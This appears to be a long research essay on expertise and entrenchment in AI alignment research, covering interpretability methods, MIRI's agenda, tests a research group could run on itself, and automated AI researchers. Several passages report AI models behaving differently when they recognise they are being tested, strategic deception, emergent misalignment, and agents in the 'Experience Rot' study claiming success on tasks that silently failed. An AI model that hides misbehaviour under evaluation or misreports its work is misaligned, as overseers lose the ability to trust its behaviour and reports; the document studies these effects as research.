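Researchers had studied neurons for years, tried to make them more readable and found them disappointing, and only then turned to SAEs. SAEs therefore differ from the smothered mate, which was the first good idea players had and kept them from seeing a simpler one.

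The third chess experiment is a better comparison. Players who had correctly rejected a plan in one position kept rejecting it after a knight move made it work again. Interpretability researchers rejected neurons on the basis of an old image model, a one-layer language model and an automated method that Cammarata now considers weak. Models and tools then improved, but much of the field continued to treat neurons as hopeless. Cammarata did too, though he was one of the people who knew most about them.

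The strongest evidence that this affected research is that earlier comparisons used a weak version of the neuron method, as Arora and colleagues found. Using activations from before the mixing required no new technology. A researcher who thought neurons had a serious chance would probably have tried it, but someone who included them only as a baseline had little reason to look for a better version. The researchers who tested SAEs against linear probes learned to put that extra effort into their baselines, but apparently nobody did the same for neurons in this kind of comparison until later.

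The delay was not very long. A first version of Arora and colleagues' work appeared in November 2025, about two years after *Towards Monosemanticity*. Some researchers had also kept studying neurons, and Tigges and colleagues cite a series of their studies from 2021 onwards.

SAEs were also a reasonable bet. Superposition was a coherent hypothesis, researchers had produced it in small artificial networks, and the neurons people had examined looked just as it predicted. SAEs then gave much more readable results on the first language model Anthropic tried. Some of the methods that now make neurons look better weren't available in 2023, including AI agents that can run experiments on one neuron after another.

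They may even be necessary for part of the network. The layers of a transformer pass information to one another through a shared channel, the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greatest, but not in the neurons. If Linsefors is right, the superposition hypothesis was partly correct, but researchers applied it too widely.

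Adopting SAEs therefore looks like sound judgement, and so does DeepMind's decision to move on. The failure to give neurons a fair second test looks more like an Einstellung effect that many researchers shared. I would not call it entrenchment in Dane's sense, because hardly anyone had worked with SAEs for more than two years. Incentives may have contributed, since SAEs offered plenty of publishable work, but researchers could also have published a successful comparison with neurons.

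### MIRI and Paul Christiano

MIRI's researchers were experts in logic, probability and decision theory. Their 2014 agenda, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, focused on questions that would remain even with unlimited computing power, such as how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. Soares and Fallenstein compared the problem to computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly given unlimited time. Practical chess programs came later, but Shannon's work showed that people understood what they were trying to build. MIRI thought nobody yet understood alignment that well.

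The programme produced substantive mathematical work. In 2016 MIRI researchers published logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The method is far too slow for practical use, but it answered a question from the 2014 agenda.

The evidence against the approach came mostly from outside MIRI. Neural networks kept improving although nobody had a theory of how they worked, so it became more likely that companies would build very capable AI before MIRI had finished its foundational research. MIRI responded quickly at first, adding a second agenda on machine-learning systems in 2016, but two of the main researchers soon left and the work stalled. In 2017 it began a new line of research that it mostly kept private. At the end of 2020 it reported that this research had largely failed, meaning that Soares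 and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. MIRI continued its agent foundations work on a smaller scale.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it now put policy first, public communication second and technical research third. It considered alignment research extremely unlikely to succeed in time and wanted governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Its agent foundations team left later that year to continue the work independently. MIRI stopped prioritizing its agenda about nine years after publishing it, though it had tried two other technical directions in between.

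This may have been a sound response to shorter timelines. In the persistence model, fewer remaining years are a reason to stay with an old approach, but the model assumes that every year of work produces some useful progress, whereas foundational research may be of little use until it is finished. If the theory needs another 15 years and AI will arrive in ten, continuing with the old approach is worth almost nothing, even for people who are extremely good at it.

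MIRI's change of direction also came partly from a change in staff. The organisation hired people for policy and communication, while the theorists who wanted to continue with agent foundations did so elsewhere. MIRI's publications show a dramatic change of approach, but many of the individual researchers kept theirs. Yudkowsky and Soares changed what they worked on, and in 2025 they published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they kept their view of why advanced AI is dangerous. Critics can call that entrenchment, and the two could reply that nothing has yet refuted their view. Their claim is about much more capable systems, so observations of today's models are unlikely to settle the disagreement.

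Paul Christiano started from some of the same mathematics. He helped produce the result about programs that cooperate by proof, and he wrote a 2013 paper with Yudkowsky and others on how a logical system could reason about its own truth. By 2016 he was arguing for prosaic alignment. He reasoned that if people might build AGI from existing methods, researchers could start working on a concrete version of the problem immediately. He thought even a failure would be useful, because it would give people a reason to avoid building such systems.

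In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip, and about 900 choices were enough. AI companies later used the same basic method to turn language models into assistants such as ChatGPT. Christiano went on to found the Alignment Research Center and returned to more mathematical work, including heuristic arguments.

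Christiano's career is a counterexample to the idea that mathematical training commits people to agent foundations. He moved towards experiments years before language models made that the obvious choice, and later moved part of the way back. But his career doesn't show whether MIRI's researchers were entrenched. Christiano had also studied the theory of machine learning, so switching would have been easier for him than for a logician. He may also have expected AGI to be developed in a different way than MIRI did, which could explain their different methods without either being rigid.

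Many theorists, including some critics of MIRI such as Kosoy, still think the old questions matter. Like Ngo, they can reply that making AI safe may take more understanding than building it does. The reply is fair, but it means that almost no evidence that could arrive in time to be useful would count against the research programme. Theorists could make the reply more convincing by naming a result that would change their minds. For example, they could name a specific failure that they think prosaic methods won't be able to fix in the next few years.

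### Cases chosen in hindsight

All three groups were chosen because they changed their methods, so the list leaves out researchers who stayed with a weakening approach and were right to do so. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun kept working on neural networks through years when most of their colleagues had lost interest. In 2000, an observer might have considered them entrenched and admired the researchers who gave up neural networks for their flexibility.

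Suppose researchers abandon 100 ideas and five later turn out to work. People will write about those five, and readers will conclude that the field regularly gives up too early, even though it was right to abandon the other 95. To estimate how often expertise misleads researchers, one would have to list the approaches, including obscure ones, before finding out what happened to them.

Knowing the outcome also makes the right choice look easier than it was. Chess experts who had already seen the shorter mate greatly overestimated how many others would find it. Someone who has read Arora and colleagues may likewise find it hard to believe that specialists used the wrong activations for so long.

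Individual cases can still refute sweeping claims. DeepMind's decision shows that specialists can give up a favourite method within eight months of a major investment in it. Cammarata's reversal shows that someone can reconsider a view their own early work helped establish. Old posts and papers let us check whether researchers complained about a proxy task before or after their method lost. But none of the cases includes equally able newcomers who saw the same evidence, so we can't tell from them how much of any delay was due to expertise.

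The conclusion about neurons is also very recent. Someone writing a history of interpretability in late 2023 could have presented the move from neurons to SAEs as a good example of how experts should respond to evidence. Inneratom-ai plans to test Cammarata's 90% estimate independently, and a much lower figure would make that account more credible again.

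## How a research group could test itself

Hindsight biases case histories, but a research group can record its own choices before anyone knows how they will turn out. The five tests proposed here could help a group work out why its members stay with their methods. No alignment group appears to have run any of them for this purpose, though people in AI and elsewhere have tried parts of most of them.

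### Small tasks with a simpler solution

A group could adapt the two-solution chess problems by setting small research tasks with known answers. For example, an organiser could train a small model to give wrong answers about one city, then ask an interpretability researcher to find the fault. An SAE might reveal it in an afternoon, and a search of the training data in ten minutes. In the one-solution version, the organiser withholds the model's internal activity, so the researcher can't use an SAE but can still search the training data.

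Suppose 30% of researchers find the better method when their usual one works, and 60% when it doesn't. If each person does one task, the number of people needed for each version is:

[1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7)]² / (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 42

Here 0.45 is the average of the two rates. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 give the test a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The group would need 84 people in total, more than most alignment groups have.

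The group could test far fewer people if each person did several tasks, half of them in each version. Each task should appear in one version for half the people and in the other for the rest, so that an unusually hard task doesn't distort the comparison. The last column of the table assumes that the familiar method hinders some people more than others, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points around the average of 30.

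| Tasks per person | People needed if everyone is equally affected | People needed if the effect varies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 84 |
| 4 | 22 | 24 |
| 8 | 12 | 15 |
| 12 | 9 | 12 |

These figures are approximate, and a result from eight tasks might not hold for other tasks.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, used a similar design to test AI coding tools. Sixteen developers listed 246 jobs that needed doing on their software projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. Because the developers had to describe each job before the draw, they couldn't tailor it to the result.

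A follow-up by the same organisation, the AI evaluator METR, went less well. According to *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, it covered 57 developers, but 30–50% reported holding back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR (2026) concluded that selection effects like this hid the true speed-up. Interpretability researchers who chose their own tasks might likewise hold back those they would hate to do without an SAE, so the organiser should choose the tasks.

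The tasks have known answers and don't affect anyone's career, so sound judgement and incentives can't easily explain a gap between the two versions, and the gap would be evidence of an Einstellung effect. An entrenched specialist might instead fail even without SAEs, on tasks that equally able newcomers solve, so organisers should record what people try as well as whether they succeed.

A specialist might also avoid the better method because they don't know how to use the software. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight research tasks, avoided this problem. Participants only described the experiments they wanted, and the same coding agent ran them for everyone. Trying an unfamiliar method then requires much less retraining. Designing good tasks takes time, however. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that theirs took about 30 hours each on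 average, though a group could use much smaller ones.

The test could mislead if participants realise, after two or three tasks, that there is always a trick. To prevent this, the organiser can mix in tasks for which the usual method is best, which would also catch people who have started avoiding it on principle. The test could also mislead if an organiser who dislikes SAEs chooses tasks that make them look bad, so someone who uses SAEs should check that the tasks are fair.

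Selection is harder to rule out, because people who strongly preferred one method when they arrived could show the same gap as people who developed that preference at work. Comparing specialists with newcomers would help a little. But even if specialists had a gap of 30 percentage points and newcomers had none, the group would need more than 20 of each, doing eight tasks apiece, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing people when they join and again two years later, with new tasks, would give better evidence that experience had changed them.

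### Forecasts written before the results

Before anyone runs an experiment, researchers can also write down how likely they think it is to succeed. The group then scores each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is the Brier score, and lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the experiment succeeds and 0.49 if it fails.

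People are often too optimistic about their own work. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, how likely their papers were to be accepted. The median answer was 70%, although respondents were told in the question that about 21% of papers had been accepted over the previous four years. The acceptance rate that year was 25.8%. Forecasts of up to 35% were quite accurate, but higher forecasts had no relationship to the result.

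These authors forecast only their own papers, so they may have been just as optimistic about other people's. A group should therefore collect forecasts for its own method and for a rival one. It is better to compare a researcher's Brier scores with those of colleagues who forecast the same experiments and use neither method. The researcher's average scores for the two methods are not enough on their own, since one set of experiments may be harder to predict.

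Suppose an SAE specialist gives SAE experiments an average success rate of 70% and experiments with rival methods 55%, while these colleagues give both 50%. The specialist is 20 points more optimistic than the colleagues about SAEs but only 5 points more optimistic about rival methods, so 15 points of the optimism are specific to SAEs. If 70% of the SAE experiments succeed, that extra confidence was sound judgement, but if only half do, the specialist overrates the method.

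*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison with AI models. Three models proposed changes to machine-learning programs, and five models, including those three, predicted how much each change would help. After adjusting for each model's general optimism and the quality of the ideas, the researchers found no favouritism. The models rated their own ideas only 0.01 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.08). The same analysis would work for people, who may well be less impartial.

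A group would need many forecasts, because even experts are bad at predicting which research idea will work better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), 25 language researchers predicted which of two published ideas had worked better, with five of them judging each pair. The majority was right on 48.9% of 45 pairs, about as good as guessing. Counting only the best forecaster on each topic raised this to 60%, but Wen and colleagues picked those forecasters using the same answers, which inflates the figure. Someone who really was right 60% of the time would need about 194 such forecasts to have an 80% chance of showing that they did better than guessing. At two a week, this would take nearly two years, so it makes sense to pool the forecasts of everyone who uses the same method.

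Outsiders' forecasts can also help show whether a group's error comes from attachment to its method. The developers in Becker and colleagues' trial predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed that it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning, who had no attachment to the tools, had predicted even larger savings, of 39% and 38%. So a large error about one's own method isn't necessarily a sign of entrenchment.

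At least one alignment team has collected forecasts of a result before publishing it. Owain Evans and colleagues found that training a model to act against people's interests in one narrow area could make it misbehave much more widely. They mixed their real findings with other plausible ones and asked researchers which they would expect. *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes Evans as saying that the researchers did not expect the real ones, although people on Twitter later called the result obvious. Evans told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that the survey was small. The survey guarded well against hindsight, but it did not compare researchers by approach, so it can't show whether some approaches left people less prepared for the result.

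Unless a group starts collecting forecasts when a researcher joins, it can't tell whether the researcher became optimistic about a method by working on it or chose it because they were already optimistic. Researchers may also forecast dishonestly if managers use the forecasts to decide whom to fund. They may also work harder to make their own method succeed, so it would help to have someone else run both methods with equal budgets.

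### Stopping criteria

Before starting a project, a group could write down what result would make it stop, when it will check for that result, and who will decide. For example, it might plan to end basic work on sparse autoencoders unless detectors built from them beat linear probes on at least three of five new kinds of jailbreak by 1 June. On that date, the group would record whether the criterion for stopping was met, whether it stopped, and its reasons if it didn't.

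Five comparisons are too few for a reliable test. A good method that beats the baseline 70% of the time would fail the test 16% of the time, and a poor one that wins only 30% of the time would pass just as often. With 15 comparisons and a requirement of eight wins, both error rates fall to 5%.

A group that always follows its criteria is unlikely to be severely entrenched, and neither the difficulty of switching nor incentives can be holding it back much. But following them in ten decisions out of ten wouldn't rule out a group that ignores one criterion in four, since such a group would have about a 6% chance of the same record. Few groups would face ten of these decisions in a year.

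A group that carries on with its method is harder to interpret. Its members may be entrenched, they may be unable to get other work funded, or they may have learned something that shows the original criterion was bad. The group could ask an outsider to judge its reasons, preferably with the method's name removed. It could also set equally strict criteria for rival methods. If it excuses its own method's failure because the proxy task was weak, but dismisses a rival that failed on the same task, the weak proxy is probably not its real reason for carrying on.

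The record is worthless if the criteria are too easy to meet. A group that expects its method to struggle may choose a distant date or a test the method can hardly fail. The group could check for this by asking a sceptical colleague how likely the method is to pass. If the sceptic says 95%, the criterion is too weak. Writing criteria may also make people more willing to abandon a method, in which case the record would understate how entrenched they were before. No alignment group appears to have published a record of which criteria it set and whether it followed them.

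### Ranking proposals without names or labels

A group can rank research proposals with the authors' names removed to see whether its members favour their friends. Removing the names of methods might also show whether they favour their own approach. The rankings will be noisy, because experienced researchers disagree a great deal about what is worth doing.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how much AI safety researchers agree when they judge proposals. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. Working alone, they agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The revised preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence matched those of researchers outside the discussion 68% of the time.

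Baig and colleagues built their final test from 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had confidently scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other experts would agree with that researcher only 77% of the time, even though the selection favoured clear cases. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that *TASTE* scores judgements against experts' preferences, not against how the research turned out. A mistaken belief shared by all the experts would raise their agreement without improving their judgement.

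Ordinary disagreement is a poor sign of entrenchment because it often has other causes. Baig and colleagues used an AI model to sort 129 disagreements by cause. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed qualities such as importance and novelty differently. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal. Some of this might disappear with more time, since a commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal.

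In December 2025, as part of the *TASTE* project, researchers entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection meeting for Anthropic's fellowship programme, without telling the selectors. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that an AI had written them. Hiding a proposal's author is evidently possible, but hiding its method is harder, because an interpretability researcher will recognise an SAE from almost any description.

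For each proposal, a group could instead show half the raters the method's usual name and the other half a plain description, such as "a tool that splits a network's activity into simpler parts". Each rater would score some proposals in each form and then guess the method. If scores typically vary by one point, the group would need about 63 ratings with the name and 63 with the description to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference. Ten people could provide these by rating 13 proposals each.

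If specialists prefer their method only when they see its name, the test has revealed a bias, because they can't be responding to the quality of the proposal. They may be attached to the method or hope it will bring their group money. If they also prefer it without the name, they may have good judgement or a taste for that sort of work, but the test can't rule out that they are entrenched, because someone who understands alignment entirely in terms of features will like any proposal to find them.

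### If retraining were free

The last test is to ask people what they would work on if they could keep their salary and standing and take as long as they needed to retrain. This mainly identifies people held back by the difficulty of switching or by incentives.

To make the answers more useful, the group could ask researchers what they would advise a new student to work on, since a student has little expertise to lose. It could also ask how many useful years they think they have left, how long retraining would take and how promising each approach is. By the earlier calculation, someone with ten years left who would need 18 months to retrain should move if their own approach is only half as promising as the alternative. The time lost to retraining would not justify staying, so the group can ask anyone in that position who stays about money, status or family.

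The group could also borrow the format of an AE Studio survey, which asked researchers for their own opinions and then for their predictions of what the community believed. Respondents generally did not expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did. In the same way, each member of a research group could be willing to change approaches but wrongly believe that everyone else is committed to the current one.

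Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence, as Gates's interviews with AI researchers suggested. In a group of eight, people may also doubt that an anonymous survey is anonymous. The group would learn more from a real offer. It could hold a draw for three months of paid work on another agenda, with a guaranteed return to the old job, and count how many people enter. Some would enter just because they want a change, so before the draw the group should also ask entrants what result would persuade them not to come back.

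## What might counter entrenchment, and how well it works

Psychologists have tested remedies for the Einstellung effect in experiments, mostly on short puzzles. There is less evidence for mixed teams and outsiders, and the alignment groups that tried their own remedies had no comparison group. No published study appears to have followed entrenched experts long enough to show that a remedy worked.

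### Warnings, and taking the method away

Warning people takes almost no effort. Luchins told some of his participants "don't be blind", which reduced the Einstellung effect by about 55%. If 80% of people would otherwise have missed the shortcut, that reduction would leave 36% still missing it. Later experiments with warnings had mixed results. In one of the more successful ones, Evangelia Chrysikou and Robert Weisberg asked people not to copy the flaws in examples they had just seen.

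The chess players had a stronger hint than Luchins's participants because they were asked to find the shortest win, but 23 of 34 still missed it. A warning makes people look for an alternative without telling them where. This is enough for the jug problems, where the alternative is a single subtraction, but it helps less when the better solution is hard to find. Even for the jug problems, *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* describes think-aloud records in which people searching for another method keep starting with the wrong part of the problem.

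All 23 chess players found the other mate when the familiar one was made impossible. A research group could imitate this by asking people to plan each project as though their usual method didn't exist. An interpretability researcher, for example, would write down how they would investigate a dishonest answer without an SAE. They should do this before starting on the usual plan, because players who had already seen the familiar mate took about twice as long to find the other one. The exercise might take an hour, whereas a permanent ban on the usual method would often rule out the best one.

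*Mind the Trap* reports that mindfulness practice made people less rigid on Luchins's jug problems. The proposed explanation is that meditation teaches people to focus on the present situation and rely less on past experience. But learning to meditate is a lot of work for a benefit measured on arithmetic puzzles, and it can't help a researcher who has never heard of the better method.

### Varied work and mixed pairs

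If Dane is right that varied tasks and attention to other fields reduce entrenchment, an interpretability researcher might benefit from spending one day a week designing evaluations. This advice is plausible, but it is based on theory, and following it would take a fifth of the researcher's time. Breadth also has disadvantages. In the study of Soviet mathematics, generalists fell behind in the subfields that changed fastest.

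Another way to bring in a second point of view is to pair people who have different training. Canham, Wiley and Mayer tested this in 2012 by comparing pairs of people who had been trained the same way with pairs who had been trained differently from each other. Pairs with different training did better on unfamiliar problems, while pairs with the same training did better on problems like the ones they had practised.

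A short training session can't entrench anyone, so the experiment is better evidence about combining knowledge than about changing old habits. It does suggest when a mixed pair is worth having. Two engineers with the same background may be the best people to run a standard evaluation the week before a release, but if models have started to recognise that evaluation, one of the engineers might do better working with a psychologist who has studied how people behave when they know someone is watching.

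### Outsiders

Outsiders have no attachment to a field's usual methods, and in innovation contests this seems to help. In 2010, Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani published a study of 166 contests in which companies invited outside scientists to solve their research problems. Scientists were more likely to win the further their own field was from the problem's.

This can be true despite the pivot penalty because a contest rewards only the best entry. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that insiders' solutions score 60 on average with a standard deviation of 10, and outsiders' score 50 with a standard deviation of 20. If scores follow a bell curve and it takes 90 to win, an outsider is about 17 times as likely to win as an insider.

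That can't be the whole explanation, because the largest pivots in Hill and colleagues' study also produced fewer of the most cited papers. Contests differ from careers in other ways that probably matter more. Scientists choose which contests to enter, so a chemist may enter one because she recognises a problem her field solved years ago. The company's specialists have presumably tried the usual methods already, so the problems it posts are ones those methods failed to solve. And the company can check whether a solution works, while a researcher who changes topic has to persuade new colleagues to read and cite the paper.

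Useful outsiders also tend to know something relevant. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) contrasts entrenched experts with "informed outsiders" and "lead users". Lead users gain their knowledge by struggling with an unsolved problem in practice. For alignment, one example might be an auditor who has spent years looking for fraud committed by people who expect to be audited.

Contests should therefore work for alignment problems that have a clear test, such as finding a hidden objective that the organisers have trained into a model. They would work much less well for choosing a new agenda. Suppose one of 100 proposals is excellent, and judges accept 90% of excellent proposals and reject 90% of the others. Their shortlist would have about 11 proposals, each with only an 8% chance of being the excellent one. If the judges all come from one agenda, they might reject the excellent proposal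 because it is unfamiliar.

The field also makes it hard for outsiders to contribute. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community that lives in a few cities, often publishes on its own forums and concentrates on a few clusters of ideas. Some NLP researchers complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability kept reinventing existing methods, a problem an outside reader could have pointed out. But closed networks save time. Alex Altair of Dovetail told Transformer that applicants he already knows are much easier to assess. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. A group in a hurry could instead pay two people from other fields to read its research plan, which might take a week.

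### Simple methods and time limits

Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted rules that could counter both Einstellung and entrenchment. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends spending a few days on simple methods before trying anything elaborate. The simple methods include changing the prompt, training a linear probe, and steering, which means altering a model's activations to change its behaviour. Researchers can also follow their curiosity, but only for a period set in advance. The team aims for two weeks, after which it drops a direction that shows no promise. Anyone who wants to continue without a proxy task should set a new time limit, but only once.

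In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes a simple method that worked. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers measured how its activations differed between prompts about a test and prompts about a real user, then subtracted the difference, after which the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them.

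The team chose that example to support its case, and it hasn't compared groups that follow its rules with groups that don't. The best evidence from its own work is a before-and-after comparison. Nanda says he learned little in the first half of 2024, when the team was mainly improving how well SAEs rebuilt activations. The team learned much more once it tested SAEs on proxy tasks.

Trying simple methods first takes little effort, so it is probably the easiest of these rules to justify. Proxy tasks can give researchers something new to fixate on. The DeepMind team warns that a lie detector could score perfectly by catching models that write "I should lie now", and still miss strategic deception. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that research aimed at understanding has to compete with simple methods that don't have its extra burdens. The methods that beat the baseline then survive,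 whether or not they explain anything.

Time limits harm slow methods most. Suppose one direction in ten is good, and a good one has a 20% chance of producing a result in any two weeks. A new direction then has a 2% chance of producing a result in its first two weeks. One that has just gone two weeks without a result has a 1.6% chance in the next two, because it is now less likely to be good. Switching is therefore slightly better if it takes no time. But if setting up the new direction takes half a week, its chance over the same two weeks falls to 1.5%, and staying is slightly better.

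That calculation assumes that a good direction could succeed at any time. If every good direction needs at least three months to show anything, a two-week limit eliminates all of them and leaves only directions that show results sooner. Logical induction, for example, appeared two years after the MIRI agenda that raised the question it addresses. A group should therefore base its limit on how long an approach would take to show results if it were good. The DeepMind team agrees that some research areas need longer limits, and describes its two weeks as a point for deciding whether to continue.

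Ngo raised a broader objection in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He thinks researchers who judge projects by their expected impact steer away from major discoveries, and points out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would lead to. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that open-ended exploration is unusually good at producing breakthroughs, but that a field also needs to be able to measure its progress. The DeepMind team concedes that aggressive time limits might sacrifice breakthroughs, but still thinks many researchers persist too long with unproductive ideas. It also expects the field to do too much curiosity-driven work, because many researchers find it the most appealing.

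Neither side has data on how often researchers give up too early. A group could collect some by choosing a few abandoned projects at random and continuing them for three more months. If none of them produced anything, the time limit would be doing little harm.

### Refine and recruitment from other sciences

In 2022 Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, ran Refine, a three-month paid programme for people who might create radically different alignment agendas. *What I Learned Running Refine*, a review by the programme's organiser, Adam Shimi, reports that none of the five participants met this goal. Two pursued ideas that were not radically different from established ones, and a third was still developing an idea. The fourth had found a way to help the field grow, and the fifth felt they needed to learn more first.

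With only five participants, this result is weak evidence against the idea. If each person had a 20% chance of creating a new agenda, all five would fail about a third of the time. Even if each had a 45% chance, all five would fail about 5% of the time. Another researcher thought that Shimi's standard was too harsh, since very few people would succeed even in a well-run programme, and that three months was too short.

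Shimi blamed the recruitment first. Refine had advertised mainly on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, a community with a strong interest in reasoning and AI risk. As a result, the applicants were alike in many ways, and he saw no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought that the selection should have put more weight on independence, and that participants should have started by surveying existing research and should have criticised models of alignment early on. This would save them from repeating old mistakes, but it might also teach them to see the problem as everyone else does. A programme could ask participants to write down their own approach before the survey, so they could later see what they had dropped and why.

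Refine's participants also wrote about 25 posts on the AI Alignment Forum, and all said they would highly recommend the programme. But Shimi decided not to run it again. He had come to doubt that producing new researchers was the right goal, because it leaves the hard question of how to solve alignment to the next generation.

Other programmes recruit directly from the sciences. PIBBSS looks for researchers who study intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems, and ILIAD brings mathematicians and physicists together with alignment theorists. Conjecture says PIBBSS had a more diverse cohort than Refine's, though it had trouble reaching the social sciences. Nobody appears to have checked whether recruits from either programme produce different agendas from equally able people who enter alignment the usual way.

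Recruiting from another science can help the field if the newcomers' habits differ from those it already has. That benefit could disappear if they join established teams and learn the standard method. Recruiting also doesn't make anyone less entrenched, and the newcomers may be entrenched in something else. Newer attempts such as AFFINE, an intensive seminar on finding new ways to frame the alignment problem, can't be judged yet because *AFFINE a retrospective* appeared only a month after the event.

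### Ideas from AI systems

AI agents can now try far more approaches than a person can. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, assigned teams of five agents to each of ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to train a small model and received a score. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions, and a second test that they didn't know about checked whether the improvement was real.

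Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The humans submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, and the humans closed 20%.

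The agents had a large advantage because they could learn from each score, while the researchers could not revise the ideas they submitted. Chen and colleagues also took the best of roughly 150 agent methods for each failure, compared with about four human ideas. The experiment therefore shows that agents are very good at searching when a test scores their attempts. It is weaker evidence that they think of things experts overlook. An AI judge gave the agents' winning methods novelty scores of 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas.

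Still, a group could use agents to check its favourite method. At about $4 an hour per agent, five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960 plus computing time, whereas eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200 at the rate in the study. If the agents find a better method within a weekend, the result is useful even if the idea isn't original, because it shows the researchers that they were using the wrong method.

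The agents also converged on a few methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Chen and colleagues attribute this convergence to the dominant literature. But the agents weren't simply stuck, since on two other failures they switched to a different type of method when it began to score better.

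Forcing agents to be different had mixed results. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals the AI judge considered novel enough, the winning methods' novelty scores rose to 64 and 66. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Giving each agent a different human idea to start from didn't help. By contrast, earlier in 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that nine agents given different starting directions improved faster than nine that chose their own, which soon converged on a few approaches. Chen and colleagues used a newer model and different tasks, either of which could explain the disagreement.

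Wen and colleagues tested AI agents on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model trains a stronger one. A score of 1 means the stronger model does as well as if it had learned from correct answers, and 0 means it does no better than its teacher. Two researchers reached 0.23 after a week of tuning existing methods, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days. However, when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas in Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Ngo had considered this line of research unpromising from the start. The agents could raise the score on the problem they were given, but they were not asked whether it was the right problem to work on.

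In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the agents had a less clear goal. They began with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the researchers' own early ideas. When experiments gave weak results and AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added qualifications or made the hypotheses less ambitious instead of developing a different approach. The coauthors disagree about whether the cause was a lack of creativity or some form of fixation.

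### Fixation in language models

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experience makes agents worse when their tools change. In one example, an agent scheduled a meeting using a calendar program that listed participants under "attendees". The program then renamed this field "guests" without notice. Many agents kept using "attendees" even though they were shown the new name. The program accepted their requests but saved meetings with no participants, and the agents reported success.

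In the version where the instructions omitted a necessary detail, agents with no experience succeeded 63% of the time, those with up-to-date experience always succeeded, and those with outdated experience succeeded 23% of the time. In another set of tasks, more experience before a change lowered success after it, from 46% with one earlier task to 26% with ten.

This is closer to the experience of an alignment researcher than the jug problems are, because the old method fails without an error message. Xu and colleagues also tested remedies:

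| Remedy | Success when the documentation was complete | Success when it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% |
| Announcing that the service had changed | 50% | – |
| Asking the agent, next to the request, to read the documentation | 99% | 25% |
| Asking the agent to check the saved result | 91% | 69% |

Announcing the change barely helped, and reading the documentation helped only if it contained the answer. Checking the result worked in both cases but took more than twice as many steps as the task needed when the agent's experience was up to date. A research group could reasonably prefer a rule that forces people to check their results over a general reminder that AI is changing, though Xu and colleagues don't claim that people and language models get stuck for the same reason.

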